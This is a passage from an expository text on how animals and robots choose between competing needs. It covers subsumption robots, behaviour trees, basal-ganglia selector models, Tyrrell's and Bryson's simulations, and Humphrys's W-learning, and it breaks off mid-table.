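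He also argued, on practical grounds, that a robot that stores a model of the room has to update it whenever people move the chairs. A robot can avoid this work by looking again each time it needs to know where a chair is. This is the point of the slogan that the world is its own best model.

Brooks may have meant to rule out less than the title of his paper suggests. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, a 2020 retrospective, quotes his later remark that critics often accused him of advocating no representation whatsoever. His main target seems to have been the objective model that traditional artificial intelligence required, in which the system keeps an entry for each object in the world and tracks that object over time. Values are not entries of that kind. As Spurrett notes, Brooks rejected representations in general without discussing preferences or utilities,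 so his denial of represented values is a by-product of this general rejection.

If a robot with no central controller can look purposeful to observers, then orderly behaviour alone is weak evidence that an agent has a central scale of value. This counts against Shizgal and Conover's inference from orderly choice in rats. The argument doesn't show that an agent without such a scale would choose well between goals that matter to different degrees, but the robots themselves provide evidence on that question.

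### Herbert the can collector

The most ambitious subsumption robot was Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built at MIT for his 1989 doctoral thesis. Its job was to find empty soda cans in an ordinary office and bring them back. More than 40 loosely coupled processes controlled the robot, and no central program tracked its progress.

The processes coordinated mostly through their effects on the robot's surroundings and body. When the laser-based can finder detected something shaped like a can, it drove the robot until its arm was in front of the object, without sending the arm a message. The arm's processes monitored the wheels and started the arm moving once the wheels stopped. The arm then used its own sensors to bring the hand to the can. When the can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, a grasp reflex closed them, and the closed hand caused the arm to retract.

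A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would close its fingers and carry on as though it had found the can itself. A robot following a stored plan might have treated this as an error, because the handover would have skipped several steps of the plan.

Subsumption had an early and dramatic success in moving robots around without collisions. Brooks's robots sped around the laboratory while others were still working out their plans. Gat considers Herbert the high point of the approach, and no other subsumption robot had matched it by the time he was writing. But he also calls it very unreliable and says there is no record of it ever completing a retrieval flawlessly, whereas Connell presented it as a working robot.

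These accounts may be compatible, since a robot can fetch a can without doing so flawlessly. A success rate would help, but roboticists of the time rarely measured one. *New Approaches*, an account of research in the field, describes a tradition of building demonstration systems to illustrate a model, usually with no control experiment and very little quantitative data. Gat designed a competing architecture, so he isn't a neutral judge, but a rival could easily have refuted his claim that nobody had surpassed Herbert if it were false.

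Even if Herbert had worked perfectly, it would have provided little evidence about how to choose between needs, because it had only one job. It never had to decide whether getting a can justified using battery charge or risking a fall down the stairs. Its successes therefore don't resolve the conflict that Kaye and Spurrett describe, which concerns choosing well between competing goals.

### Where the approach stalled

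Gat suspects that subsumption reached a limit because it had no good way of managing complexity. He quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had tried the architecture and complained mainly that it wasn't modular enough. Higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so a designer can't develop the layers independently, and a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle can require redesigning the whole controller.

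Hartley also found that coordination through the world, as in Herbert, seldom worked, because very similar states of the world could call for different actions depending on the context. For example, a robot standing still in front of a can might be about to pick it up or might have just put it down. Finally, Hartley objected that ranking one behaviour above another was sometimes quite artificial, and that the lower one sometimes ought to win.

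Another problem was lack of memory. Sonar can miss a wall when the sound bounces off it at an angle, so a robot that relies only on its current readings may drive into the wall. Gat points out that the robot would do better to remember that a wall was in front of it a moment ago.

Some later designs kept the layers but changed how they interacted. In Tooth, a small robot completed in 1989, the higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their results. Tooth collected styrofoam cups and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. It had two simple processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each, and according to Gat it ran many dozens of trials without a failure, though he concedes that Herbert's task was much more ambitious. But giving Tooth a different task required rewriting its program.

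At least three groups then developed, more or less independently, control systems with three components. The controller links sensors to motors in fast feedback loops, with almost no memory. The sequencer records what has happened and selects which of the controller's behaviours should run. The deliberator does slow work such as planning, and the sequencer may switch behaviours several times before the deliberator produces a result. Gat thinks the division makes sense because it separates processes that need no memory from those that record the past and those that predict the future.

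This history is weak evidence that a common currency is better, because the faults that Gat and Hartley describe are mostly tangled wiring and a lack of memory. The designs that replaced subsumption fixed these with better interfaces and stored state, and a sequencer can choose behaviours with conditional rules that assign no values. Only Hartley's complaint that lower layers should sometimes win bears directly on how an agent should trade one need against another.

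### Hormones, behaviour trees and modes

Brooks moved away from strictly fixed priorities. In *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, he described Attila, a six-legged robot with 150 sensors and 23 actuators, which he intended to explore planets without human commands. Attila would have to recharge itself, sleep at night, climb, recover from falls and take measurements. Brooks asked whether conflicts between such behaviours should be resolved by fixed priorities or by priorities that could change as the robot ran. He proposed a system modelled on hormones, drawing on research into lobsters.

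In this system, any process in the robot can raise the level of a condition, such as "panic" or "drowsiness". Contributions add up, to a maximum level of 15. By default the level falls by one unit every twelve seconds, so even maximum panic is gone after three minutes. The conditions determine the levels of artificial hormones, such as "adrenaline" and "sleepine", which raise or lower the activation of each behaviour. A behaviour switches on when its activation passes a threshold. For example, after travelling over rough ground, the robot is more likely to react fearfully when something touches its whisker.

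The slug's hormone blocks feeding outright, whereas Attila's hormones vary in strength and can act together. But the robot checks each behaviour's activation only against that behaviour's own threshold. Finding the behaviour with the highest activation would take a further mechanism, such as a central selector that compares salience. Brooks expected the hormone system to suit basic survival and movement. He thought that more complex behaviour would need other forms of arbitration, and that the number of conditions had to stay small or their interactions would become unwieldy. At the time, his group had programmed only low-level survival and walking, so Attila had not yet tested the full scheme.

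Behaviour trees are a tidier form of the older priority scheme. Game developers popularised them in the 2000s to control characters, and roboticists later adopted them. The program runs through the tree from the top many times a second. Each branch returns a status of success, failure or still running. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A "fallback" node tries its branches from left to right and stops at the first one that doesn't fail.

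A designer could control the animal in the clearing with one fallback node and three branches:

1. If there is any scent of a predator, hide.
2. If thirsty, go to the pool and drink.
3. Otherwise, forage under cover.

If the wind brings a scent while the animal is drinking, the first branch no longer fails on the next pass, and the animal hides. When the scent clears, that branch fails again and the animal returns to the pool. If the designer swaps the first two branches, a thirsty animal will walk past a predator to get a drink. The order of the branches is the tree's only information about the relative importance of safety and water.

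Behaviour trees avoid much of the trouble that Hartley had with subsumption. A branch interacts with the rest of the tree only through its reports, so a designer can replace it without rewiring the others. Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren showed in 2017 that behaviour trees generalise the subsumption architecture, with the layers becoming branches of a fallback node. A designer who wants trade-offs can use a node that scores its branches and runs the one with the highest score, but this brings a scale of value back into that part of the tree.

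Animals seem to do something similar when they switch from one mode, such as foraging, to another. In each mode, an animal can use only part of its repertoire, and it gathers the information relevant to that part. A simple process can handle the switch. Spurrett describes an animal that starts to flee when the risk it detects passes a threshold and continues until it has separate evidence that it is safe. Having separate conditions for starting and stopping prevents dithering. If the animal flees when a predator's scent reaches a strength of 6 and stops only when it falls to 2, small changes around 6 won't make it switch back and forth.

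### Sterelny's case for a fixed hierarchy

Robots like Herbert show that override rules can produce useful behaviour. Sterelny makes the more ambitious claim that a fixed ranking of drives is enough for most animals. He bases this claim on the reliability of signals inside the body, which he contrasts with signals from the outside world.

An animal's environment includes other organisms that benefit from misleading it. A cuckoo lays an egg that closely resembles a reed warbler's, and a warbler that can't tell the difference raises the cuckoo's chick. No single cue is enough to identify the cuckoo's egg, so the warbler does better by combining several, such as whether it has laid any eggs yet this season and whether it has seen a cuckoo nearby. Sterelny argues that nothing inside the body benefits from faking thirst, so each drive can just respond to its own signal.

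Spurrett thinks this is too optimistic about the body. Genes within one individual can have conflicting interests, and any large animal hosts other organisms with their own interests. Honest signals can also be slow, because the state of the body often depends on several organs that signal at different speeds and take time to respond to what the animal does. An animal that drank until every sign of dehydration had gone might drink far too much.

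These points weaken Sterelny's argument but don't quite defeat it, because a fixed hierarchy could cope with some noise and delay. The more serious problem is that even perfect information about needs doesn't determine how far to sacrifice one for another. Spurrett's three main replies all concern this problem.

His first reply is that an animal still has choices to make within a mode. Suppose a foraging animal can walk one minute to a bush with 30 calories or four minutes to a bush with 90, and that eating takes no time. The near bush yields 30 calories a minute and the far one 22.5, so the near one is better if there are plenty of similar bushes. A rule that ranks feeding above resting doesn't help with this choice. Sterelny could fairly answer that the animal can choose by comparing calories per minute, without a scale that also covers water and danger. So the foraging example supports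 values within a mode more than it supports a common currency.

The second reply is that switching modes is itself a trade-off. When foraging, very hungry animals often tolerate risks that well-fed ones avoid, which a rule that ignored hunger couldn't explain. But Spurrett grants that this sensitivity to hunger doesn't show that a single system of preferences covers everything the animal does. A threshold for fleeing that rises with hunger would produce the same behavior.

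### What fixed priority costs

Spurrett's third reply is that fixed hierarchies miss available gains. He has in mind a lexical ordering, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If safety comes before water, the animal considers water only when its options are equally safe.

Suppose that crossing to the pool carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a fatal attack, and that staying under cover carries none. An animal that puts safety from predators first will stay under cover even when a drink would save its life, because no amount of water can make up for any difference in risk. If it had no other water, it would certainly die, whereas crossing once a day for thirty days would give it about a 97 per cent chance (0.999³⁰) of surviving the predators.

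A defender of fixed priority can handle this case by having the predator system switch on only when the risk exceeds one in 500. The animal then crosses at a risk of one in 1,000 and drinks. But it will also accept that risk for a sip it hardly needs, and if the risk rises to one in 400, it will refuse to cross even when it is close to dying of thirst.

As in the earlier examples, the threshold could rise with thirst. A mildly thirsty animal might accept a risk of one in 10,000, a very thirsty one a risk of one in 1,000, and a desperate one a risk of one in 10. This works much better, but the priority is no longer fixed. The thresholds amount to a rate of exchange between thirst and risk that applies only to this pair of needs.

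How much an animal loses by following a truly fixed priority depends on how often that priority is wrong. In the earlier example, drinking was worth 8 to a very thirsty animal when open ground carried a moderate danger, and foraging was worth 3, so an animal that always gave way to danger would lose 5 each time. If this happened one day in a hundred, the average loss would be 0.05 a day, and the machinery for comparing values might well use up more than that. If it happened every other day, the loss would be 2.5 a day. Strict orderings may produce perfectly consistent choices, and Spurrett accepts that they can make hard choices more tractable. Animals lose least by following them when one side of the conflict nearly always matters more. By not feeding while it lays eggs, *Pleurobranchaea* avoids eating its offspring and probably loses little, since it misses only those meals.

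## A central selector, and tests in simulated animals and robots

A danger threshold that rises with thirst resolves only the conflict between drinking and hiding. An animal with many needs would require a similar adjustment for every pair of them. An intermediate design avoids this by adding a central selector. The task systems stay separate, and each computes the urgency of its action, called its salience, from its own inputs. Each system sends its salience to the selector as a single number. The selector gives control of the body to the system with the highest salience and blocks the others.

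In the clearing, thirst and the sight of water might give drinking a salience of 6, while mild hunger gives feeding 3 and clean air gives hiding 0, so the animal drinks. The selector needs only these three numbers, not any information about water or predators.

### What a good selector has to do

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, proposed that vertebrates have a central selector in the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain that strongly influence movement. They began by asking what any mechanism would need to select actions well.

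Salience should depend on the animal's state, such as its energy reserves, and on its surroundings, such as the sight of food. Even a fairly weak sign of danger should interrupt a meal, so the signals from some systems need extra weight. An action should end when it has worked, when it plainly isn't working, or when a more salient one interrupts it. An action that is only slightly more salient than the others should still take over quickly and completely, because an animal that walked partly towards the pool and partly towards the bushes would reach neither.

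A single competition isn't enough for a whole body. Most people can walk and chew gum at the same time, because separate competitions can control the legs and the jaws. But some combinations that the muscles allow are still unwise, such as walking forwards while looking backwards. Redgrave and colleagues therefore add higher levels of selection, which limit what the lower levels can choose. *Project Sid* (2024) describes a similar problem in software agents playing the game Minecraft. Each agent ran several modules at once, so one module could make the agent promise someone a pickaxe while another sent it exploring. The designers fixed this by broadcasting one module's decision to the rest.

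### How the basal ganglia could release one action

*A robot model of the basal ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2006) describes a computer model of the circuit. Each candidate action has its own channel through the basal ganglia. Signals from almost the whole brain arrive at two input structures, the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus, and the activity of a channel's input cells represents the salience of its action. The output structures constantly inhibit the parts of the brain that produce movement, and the circuit starts an action by lifting this inhibition for that action.

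The competition between channels has three main parts:

1. Striatal cells inhibit the output cells of their own channel, which loosens the brake on that action. Most of these cells stay inactive until many signals reach them at once, so weak bids have little effect.
2. The subthalamic nucleus excites the output cells of every channel, which tightens all the brakes together.
3. The most salient channel loosens its own brake by more than the shared excitation tightens it. Its action goes ahead, while the other brakes hold or tighten.

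A further pathway regulates the balance between the loosening and the tightening.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose every brake rests at 5. The shared excitation adds a third of the total salience to each brake, and each channel subtracts its own salience from its brake. An action starts when its brake falls to 3 or below.

| | Drinking | Feeding | Hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
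| Salience in clean air | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Resulting brake | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Salience with a fresh scent | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Resulting brake | 5 | 8 | 2 |

The scent stops the animal drinking even though the salience of drinking is still 6. In the toy version, if all three saliences are 6, every brake ends up at 5 and the animal does nothing.

An animal that always picks the action with the highest salience keeps switching when two saliences are close. Suppose drinking has a salience of 6 and feeding 5.9. After a few sips, the salience of drinking falls to 5.8, so the animal walks to the bushes to feed. After a few mouthfuls, the salience of feeding falls to 5.7, so the animal walks back to the pool. If this continues, it spends much of its day walking between the two.

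The circuit remedies this with feedback through the thalamus, a relay between the basal ganglia and the cortex. Releasing the brake on an action also frees part of the thalamus, which then excites the cortical cells that send input to the winning channel. This raises the current action's salience. If the feedback adds 1 unit, the animal in the example keeps drinking until the underlying salience of drinking falls below 4.9.

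Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, measured the effect in a recent version of the model. With two channels tied and noise in the input, the model switched between them twice in 1,000 steps, while a rule that always chose the channel with the larger signal switched 500 times.

Persistence also has some justification in terms of value. If the animal leaves the pool, it has to walk to the bushes, so staying is worth a little more than it would be based on thirst and hunger alone. But a fixed bonus of 1 would be the same whether the bushes were two steps away or two hundred, so it could only roughly reflect the walking that a switch requires.

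### The wiring argument

Task systems could also settle their conflicts without a selector if each one inhibited all the others. The most active system would suppress its rivals, which would then inhibit it less, and its lead would grow until it won. Redgrave and colleagues accept that this arrangement is widespread in nervous systems, but they argue that it needs too many connections to work between systems scattered across the brain.

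If *n* systems inhibit one another directly, each needs a link to every other system, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) links. With a central selector, each system needs one link to the selector and one back, which makes 2*n*. Ten systems therefore need 90 links for mutual inhibition and 20 with a selector. Adding an eleventh system requires 20 more links for mutual inhibition but only 2 more with a selector. Redgrave and colleagues credit the comparison to Snaith and Holland, who followed McFarland.

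A central selector saves links only when there are more than three systems. With three, it and mutual inhibition need 6 links each, and with two, mutual inhibition needs only 2 links while a central selector needs 4. *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?* (Prescott, 2007) gives an example that fits this pattern, in which mammals switch between sleep and waking partly through two sets of cells that inhibit each other.

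The figure of 2*n* also leaves out the wiring inside the selector, which has to bring all the channels together. This matters less than it seems to, because the internal links can be short. Prescott points out that distant regions can't stay as densely connected as brains get larger, so it is more useful to reduce the number of long links.

A more serious limit is that the argument compares a selector only with mutual inhibition. A fixed ranking can need fewer links than either. If each system overrides the next one down, ten systems need nine links. A selector is more flexible than a fixed ranking but needs moderately more wiring.

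Redgrave and colleagues also argue from modularity. If choosing is a separate job from drinking or fleeing, evolution or a designer can improve the way an animal drinks without disturbing the way it chooses. A selector should therefore reduce the problem that Hartley had with subsumption, but it doesn't remove it. A new system needs only two links, but its salience also has to be on the right scale. If its salience values are ten times too high, it will win nearly every competition.

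None of this shows that every animal has a selector. Prescott notes that jellyfish largely manage without one, and that vertebrates keep some fixed overrides. For example, many fish have a pair of giant nerve cells that fire during a sudden escape turn. Removing these cells barely weakens the turn, so they may mainly shut off competing behaviour when a delay could kill the fish. Prescott, Bryson and Seth (2007) add in *Modelling natural action selection* that an animal might change from one pattern of behaviour to another with no identifiable switch inside it.

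### Whether salience is a kind of value

Redgrave and colleagues write that a central selector needs the salience of all its competitors in "some common currency" so that it can compare them. Prescott says more cautiously that activity in the striatum "may" form such a currency. Signals that compete on strength must share a scale, so they have a common currency in that limited sense, but the scale need not measure the worth of the actions.

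The definitions of salience don't settle whether it measures value. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues define it as an action's propensity for selection. Girard, Filliat and colleagues put the same circuit into a simulated robot in *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model*, and treat salience as the commitment to perform an action. Neither definition mentions any benefit to the agent.

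Suppose a designer triples the strength of the feeding signal, from 3 to 9. The animal now eats when it should drink, and may die of thirst. The food is worth no more than before, so the new number is wrong if salience represents value, but it can't be wrong if salience is only signal strength.

A selector meets only half of Spurrett's test for a proximal currency. It guarantees that the agent uses the saliences, but whether they carry information about worth depends on how evolution, learning or a designer set them.

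Even well-set saliences may not form a full scale of value. A selector that picks the action with the highest salience responds only to the order of the saliences. The size of the gaps between them matters only when the selector has something like persistence, because a bonus of 1 for the current action can reverse a gap of 0.1 but not a gap of 3.

A single number per system also leaves out second preferences. In the earlier example, which used a weighted sum, more danger at the pool made the animal forage under cover instead. With separate saliences, a fresh scent makes hiding win, so the animal stops eating too, even though the bushes are safe. The predator system's number represents only the pressure to hide, not which other actions would be safe enough.

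A designer can fix this by making the salience of drinking fall as the scent gets stronger. Montes-Gonzalez's robots work in a similar way, with the salience of each channel computed as a weighted sum of the same four inputs. But if the salience of drinking is thirst minus danger, this is the same weighted sum that the common-currency architecture uses. So there is probably no general answer to whether salience is value. The more fully each system's salience reflects the drawbacks that other systems detect, the closer the design comes to a common currency.

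### Tyrrell's simulated animal

In his 1993 Edinburgh doctoral thesis, Toby Tyrrell compared five selection mechanisms in one simulated world. Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* describes that world and adds a sixth mechanism. The animal is a small male omnivore. It has to find water and several kinds of food, escape predators on the ground and in the air, avoid cliffs, herds and poison, groom itself, sleep in its den, and court mates. It is blind at night, and it usually misperceives anything not right beside it unless it rears up to look around, which exposes it. Its score is the number of times it mates before it dies.

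Two of Tyrrell's mechanisms came from Clark Hull's drive theory and Konrad Lorenz's "psycho-hydraulic" model of motivation, both theories of animal behaviour. Two came from artificial intelligence: a layered network by Rosenblatt and Payton, and a network by Pattie Maes in which activation spreads between behaviours. The fifth was Tyrrell's extension of Rosenblatt and Payton's network. It performed best, and he considered it nearly optimal.

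In Tyrrell's extended network, every system keeps adding support to particular actions or taking it away until the final choice, and the animal performs the action with the most support. Eating under cover could therefore gain support from both hunger and fear. Tyrrell called such actions compromise candidates and thought they accounted for a large part of the network's advantage. He also subtracted penalties for delay and uncertainty, so the animal might prefer a small meal nearby to a large one that was distant and poorly remembered.

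This is fairly close to a common currency, but a weighted sum wasn't the best way to combine the support, at least in this world. Tyrrell got significantly better results with a rule that treated the strongest input for an action and the strongest input against it separately.

Bryson's controller, Edmund, works more like the behaviour trees described earlier. It has a ranked list of drives, each with a trigger, and on each cycle it runs the highest-ranked drive whose trigger is on. Fleeing ranks first, mating second, and finding food near the bottom. After Edmund runs the drive to check for predators or the drive to head home in the evening, it skips that drive for at least five cycles so that lower-ranked drives can run.

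Bryson ran Tyrrell's own code for his network, so she couldn't have weakened it by building it badly. She tested both animals in Tyrrell's standard world and his three variants, and then made food much scarcer. The scores are average matings per life:

| World | Bryson's animal | Tyrrell's animal | Bryson's, scarce food | Tyrrell's, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
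| Altered perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Poorer navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement and energy costs | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Bryson's animal won in three worlds and lost in the fourth, with both normal and scarce food. Each of these differences was statistically significant. With normal food, her animal averaged 8.5 over the four worlds and the other averaged 8.3, but Bryson reports that this overall gain was not significant. With scarce food, her animal had a much clearer lead, averaging 8.3 to the other's 6.1. She concludes that paying attention to one thing at a time can beat weighing everything at once, which the scores support in some worlds but not all.

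The tuning makes the comparison harder to interpret. The animal's poor senses often made it detect predators that weren't there. If it fled every time, it hardly mated, and if it ignored them, it died young. Bryson couldn't work out the right balance by reasoning, so she ran 4,400 trials with random values for six thresholds, which governed when the animal fled, watched for predators, sought shelter or avoided dangerous places. She then retested the best few sets, and the winning set raised the animal's score by 25 per cent. With normal food, the tuned animal beat Tyrrell's by between 11 and 19 per cent, so it would probably have lost without that search.

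The thresholds also make it harder to claim that Edmund does without a currency. Bryson's search used the number of matings to trade safety against mating. That number is an ultimate currency, and nothing inside the simulated animal represents it, as with the bird and its clutch size.

Bryson's best argument may be about design effort. Her controller had 26 thresholds, and only 6 needed values outside a few standard ones. Tyrrell's network had 264 weights, of which 75 were not 1 or −1. She argues that finding a good design is the main bottleneck, whether the designer is a person or evolution, and that a simpler controller is easier to get right. This is a disadvantage of weighing everything together, even if a perfectly tuned network would be better.

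Her results also weaken the case for compromise actions. In the last round of changes she removed Edmund's only compromise action. Prescott, Bryson and Seth report that Crabbe later modelled compromise directly, in simple settings with things to approach and avoid, and found that it usually brought little benefit. Sometimes it does harm. Scheutz and Andronache, in *Architectural Mechanisms for Dynamic Changes of Behavior Selection Strategies in Behavior-Based Systems*, give the example of an agent that could reach its goal by going left and then down, but is blocked by an obstacle when it blends the two into a diagonal.

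Crabbe suggested that compromise may matter more between whole behaviours, such as getting food and finding shelter, than between movements. Eating under cover is a compromise between behaviours, so his negative results for movements are little evidence about whether the animal in the clearing should stay by the bushes.

### Robots with a basal ganglia selector

Prescott, Montes González and colleagues put their model of the basal ganglia into a Khepera, a small mobile robot. In earlier simulations they had given the model clean, hand-made signals, so it was unclear whether it would work with noisy sensors and real wheels.

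They ran three experiments. In the first, they tested the model without the robot on a systematic range of salience combinations. In the second, the robot carried out a foraging task based on observations of animals, while its motivations and what it sensed kept changing. It selected actions effectively under a wide range of conditions and produced orderly sequences of behaviour. In the third, the robot faced several highly salient alternatives at once, and its behaviour partly broke down. In engineering terms this is a fault, but it resembled the behaviour of animals in conflict, which is mild evidence that the model has something in common with a real brain.

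These trials tested switching between behaviours that the researchers had designed by hand. They show that the circuit can select one behaviour and stay with it when given suitable saliences, but they give little evidence about whether an animal could arrive at them.

Girard and colleagues' simulated robot shows how much a designer can build into those numbers. It takes in "potential energy" in one kind of zone and converts it into usable energy in another, and a full load of usable energy lasts 33 minutes. If *E* is its usable energy and *P* its potential energy, each between 0 and 1, its two motivations are:

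motivation to take in energy = 1 − *P*

motivation to convert energy = (1 − *E*) × √(1 − (1 − *P*)²)

When the robot has nothing to convert, *P* is 0 and so is the second motivation, however low its usable energy is. With a full store, *P* is 1 and the second motivation is 1 − *E*. The salience calculation uses these sensible rules, so the selector receives signals that already reflect what each action could achieve. The robot's fear, by contrast, is a constant that sets how strongly dangerous areas repel it. Girard and colleagues chose that constant, which largely determines how the robot trades off energy against danger.

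Montes-Gonzalez used simulated evolution to set some of these numbers. He placed pairs of simulated e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, in a walled arena one metre square. Each pair had 60 seconds to find a feeding zone that a robot could detect only by driving over it. The robots could also send each other a one-bit signal. Their score was the fraction of the time they spent in the feeding zone.

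In one condition, an evolved neural network alone controlled each robot. In the others, the network was one channel in the basal ganglia selector and competed with built-in behaviours for exploring and avoiding obstacles.

| Controller | Score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.587 | 3 |
| Selector with evolved priorities | 0.362 | 3 |
| Selector with hand-set priorities and a built-in feeding behaviour | 0.336 | 1 |
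| Selector with hand-set priorities | 0.257 | 1 |

The built-in behaviours seem to have caused most of the loss. In the lowest-scoring version, they took control in about a third of the steps, nearly always when the robot was away from the food, and interrupted the network's search. The avoidance behaviour also treated the other robot as an obstacle when the two needed to share the feeding zone, although only 5 of 46 departures from the food followed an avoidance movement. When evolution could change the priorities, it weakened avoidance in all three runs, cutting the weight on the obstacle detector from 0.9 to between 0.53 and 0.79.

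This result comes from one task with very few runs, and it is only weak evidence against selectors in general. The selector still worked as intended, including holding on to the current action, but two of its three channels made poor proposals for a task that depended on a partner. The result doesn't support a common currency either, because the network alone turned sensor input directly into wheel movements without comparing separate options.

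The experiment does show that setting the scale is difficult even when evolution does it instead of a human designer. Evolution could presumably have reduced the built-in saliences until the network was almost always in control, which should have brought the score close to 0.587. But after 150 generations the network was in control between 38 and 69 per cent of the time. Montes-Gonzalez suggests that a selector might do better choosing among several learned proposals instead of fixed reflexes. The saliences would then probably have to be learned too, since a designer can't easily set the scale for proposals that don't exist yet.

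## Separately trained task systems that compete for control

Montes-Gonzalez's robots did poorly even when simulated evolution set their saliences. In modular reinforcement learning, each task system has a private reward, such as 1 for picking up food and 0 otherwise, and uses it to learn a number for how good each action is in each situation.

The usual method is Q-learning, a kind of temporal-difference learning that stores a value for each action in each situation. The update is the one from the thirsty animal's trips to the pool, applied to the action *a* that the creature has just taken in situation *s*:

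Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here max Q(s′, b) is the system's highest value for any action *b* in the new situation. Every system can make this correction after every step, even when another system chose the action, because each receives its own reward and information about what the body did. A food system therefore keeps learning about food while a safety system controls the body.

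### Why train the systems separately

Each system can ignore anything irrelevant to its own task. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated rabbit on a 5 × 5 grid with one piece of food and one wolf. Each of the three can be on any of 25 squares, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 situations. A food system needs only the positions of the rabbit and the food, and a safety system only those of the rabbit and the wolf, so each faces 25² = 625 situations. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* gives a similar reason for modelling people as a set of separate systems. Natural scenes contain many relevant objects, and the computation a single learner needs grows exponentially with the number of things it has to track.

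Humphrys tested separate learning on a simulated house robot. It had to vacuum up dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way, and return to a plug to recharge and empty its bag. He first tried a single Q-learner with one points system for everything, including 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and −1 for getting in the family's way. The 10.8 million combinations of situation and action were far too many to visit, so he used neural networks to generalise between them. This robot scored 6.285 points per 100 steps. A program he wrote by hand, with a fixed ranking of fires, then people, then a full bag, then dirt, scored 8.612.

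A robot with five separate Q-learners, one for each job, did much better, scoring 13.641. The plug learner, for example, needed only the direction of the plug, which had ten possible values. A sixth learner acted as a switch and learned from the overall points which of the five to follow in each situation.

Humphrys concluded that the best policy interleaves the goals instead of ranking them. This is decent evidence against fixed priority in this world, although a better programmer might have written a better ranking. It isn't evidence against a common scale of value, because the switch learned from the same points as the single learner. The single learner struggled because it had so much to learn, and Humphrys accepts that nothing could beat a single Q-learner with a full table, unlimited time and a world that met the method's assumptions.

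### Three rules for settling a conflict

Humphrys wanted to do without the overall points and let the systems' own values settle each conflict. Suppose an animal can go left or right, and its food and safety systems have learned these values:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Food system | 10 | 8 |
| Safety system | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 11 | 10 |

The simplest rule is that the highest bid wins. Each system bids the value of its best action, so the food system's 10 beats the safety system's 2 and the animal goes left. A second rule adds the two systems' values for each action, and left wins by 11 to 10. A third rule favors the system that would lose more if the other's action were chosen. The food system would lose 2 if the animal went right, and the safety system would lose 1 if it went left, so the animal again goes left.

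The strongest-bid rule ignores how much a system would lose if it didn't get its preferred action. If the food system valued right at 9.99 instead of 8, it would still bid 10 and win, although it would lose only 0.01 by going right. The other two rules depend on differences in value between actions. With two systems and two actions, they always choose the same action, because left has the larger sum exactly when the food system would lose more by going right than the safety system would by going left.

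The two rules can disagree when there are more systems or actions. Suppose the animal also has a water system that would lose 1.5 if it went left. The safety and water systems would then lose 2.5 together if the animal went left, while the food system would lose 2 if it went right, so the sum favours right. The largest single loss is still the food system's 2, which favours left. Or suppose there is a middle path that the food system values at 9.5 and the safety system at 1.9. The summing rule would choose this path, with a total of 11.4, even though neither system proposes it. Tyrrell's network could find this kind of compromise action.

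Summing gets the most in total, while the largest-loss rule protects each need from the worst setbacks. Humphrys calls his version of the largest-loss rule "fair". There is little evidence on performance, but Simpkins and Isbell report that a variant of the largest-loss rule did worse than summing on problems like the rabbit's.

### How W-learning works

A system can't work out its loss in advance if it has no information about what the others will do. Humphrys, in *W-learning*, proposed that each system learn its bid from what happens when another system prevails. For each situation, a system stores a number, W, which is the strength of its bid there. On every step:

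1. Each system proposes its best action and bids its W for the current situation.
2. The creature carries out the proposal with the highest W.
3. All the systems update their Q-values from their own rewards.
4. Each losing system compares the value it predicted for its own proposal with what it actually got, which is its reward plus its discounted value for the new situation. It then moves its W towards the difference:

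W ← (1 − α)W + α(predicted − actual)

The winner's W doesn't change. If the winner updated its W too, its predicted and actual values would be equal on average, so its W would fall towards zero. Another system would then overtake it, and the competition would never settle.

In the example, suppose the systems have already learned their Q-values, both W's start at 0, the food system wins the first tie, and α is ¾.

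| Visit | System in control | Other system's loss | Food W afterwards | Safety W afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Safety | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Food | 1 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| 4 | Food | 1 | 1.5 | 0.98 |

The safety system's W approaches 1 and never reaches 1.5, so the food system keeps control in this situation. If a predator were close by, the safety system would probably have more to lose and would take control.

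A system's bid, W, depends on which other systems are present. If the winning system's action suits the food system almost as well as the action the food system would have chosen, the food system loses little and its W stays low. A fixed measure of importance, such as the gap between a system's best and worst actions, can't account for which other systems are present.

However, W-learning only approximates the largest-loss rule. If the safety system's W had started at 3, the food system's W would have risen towards 2 and stopped there, leaving the safety system in control even though it had less to lose. Humphrys claims only that the system with the most to lose is the most likely to win.

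Humphrys tested the method on a simulated robot that carried food to a nest, one piece at a time, among predators that moved at random. One of the robot's three systems received a reward for picking up food, one for arriving at the nest and one for getting out of a predator's sight. He tried five sizes for each reward, from 0.1 to 0.9, in all 125 combinations. The best forager had rewards of 0.7 for picking up food, 0.1 for arriving at the nest and 0.5 for getting out of sight. It brought home 7.220 pieces of food per 100 steps and had 0.050 encounters with predators.

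In a second experiment, he used a genetic algorithm, a form of simulated evolution, to search for good reward sizes. The fitness score was a weighted sum of food gained minus predators met, and Humphrys varied the weights. With a weight of 1 on food, the results were:

| Weight on predators | Food per run | Encounters per run | Share of situations controlled by food, nest and predator systems |
|---|---|---|---|
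| 1 | 3.650 | 0.410 | 49%, 35%, 16% |
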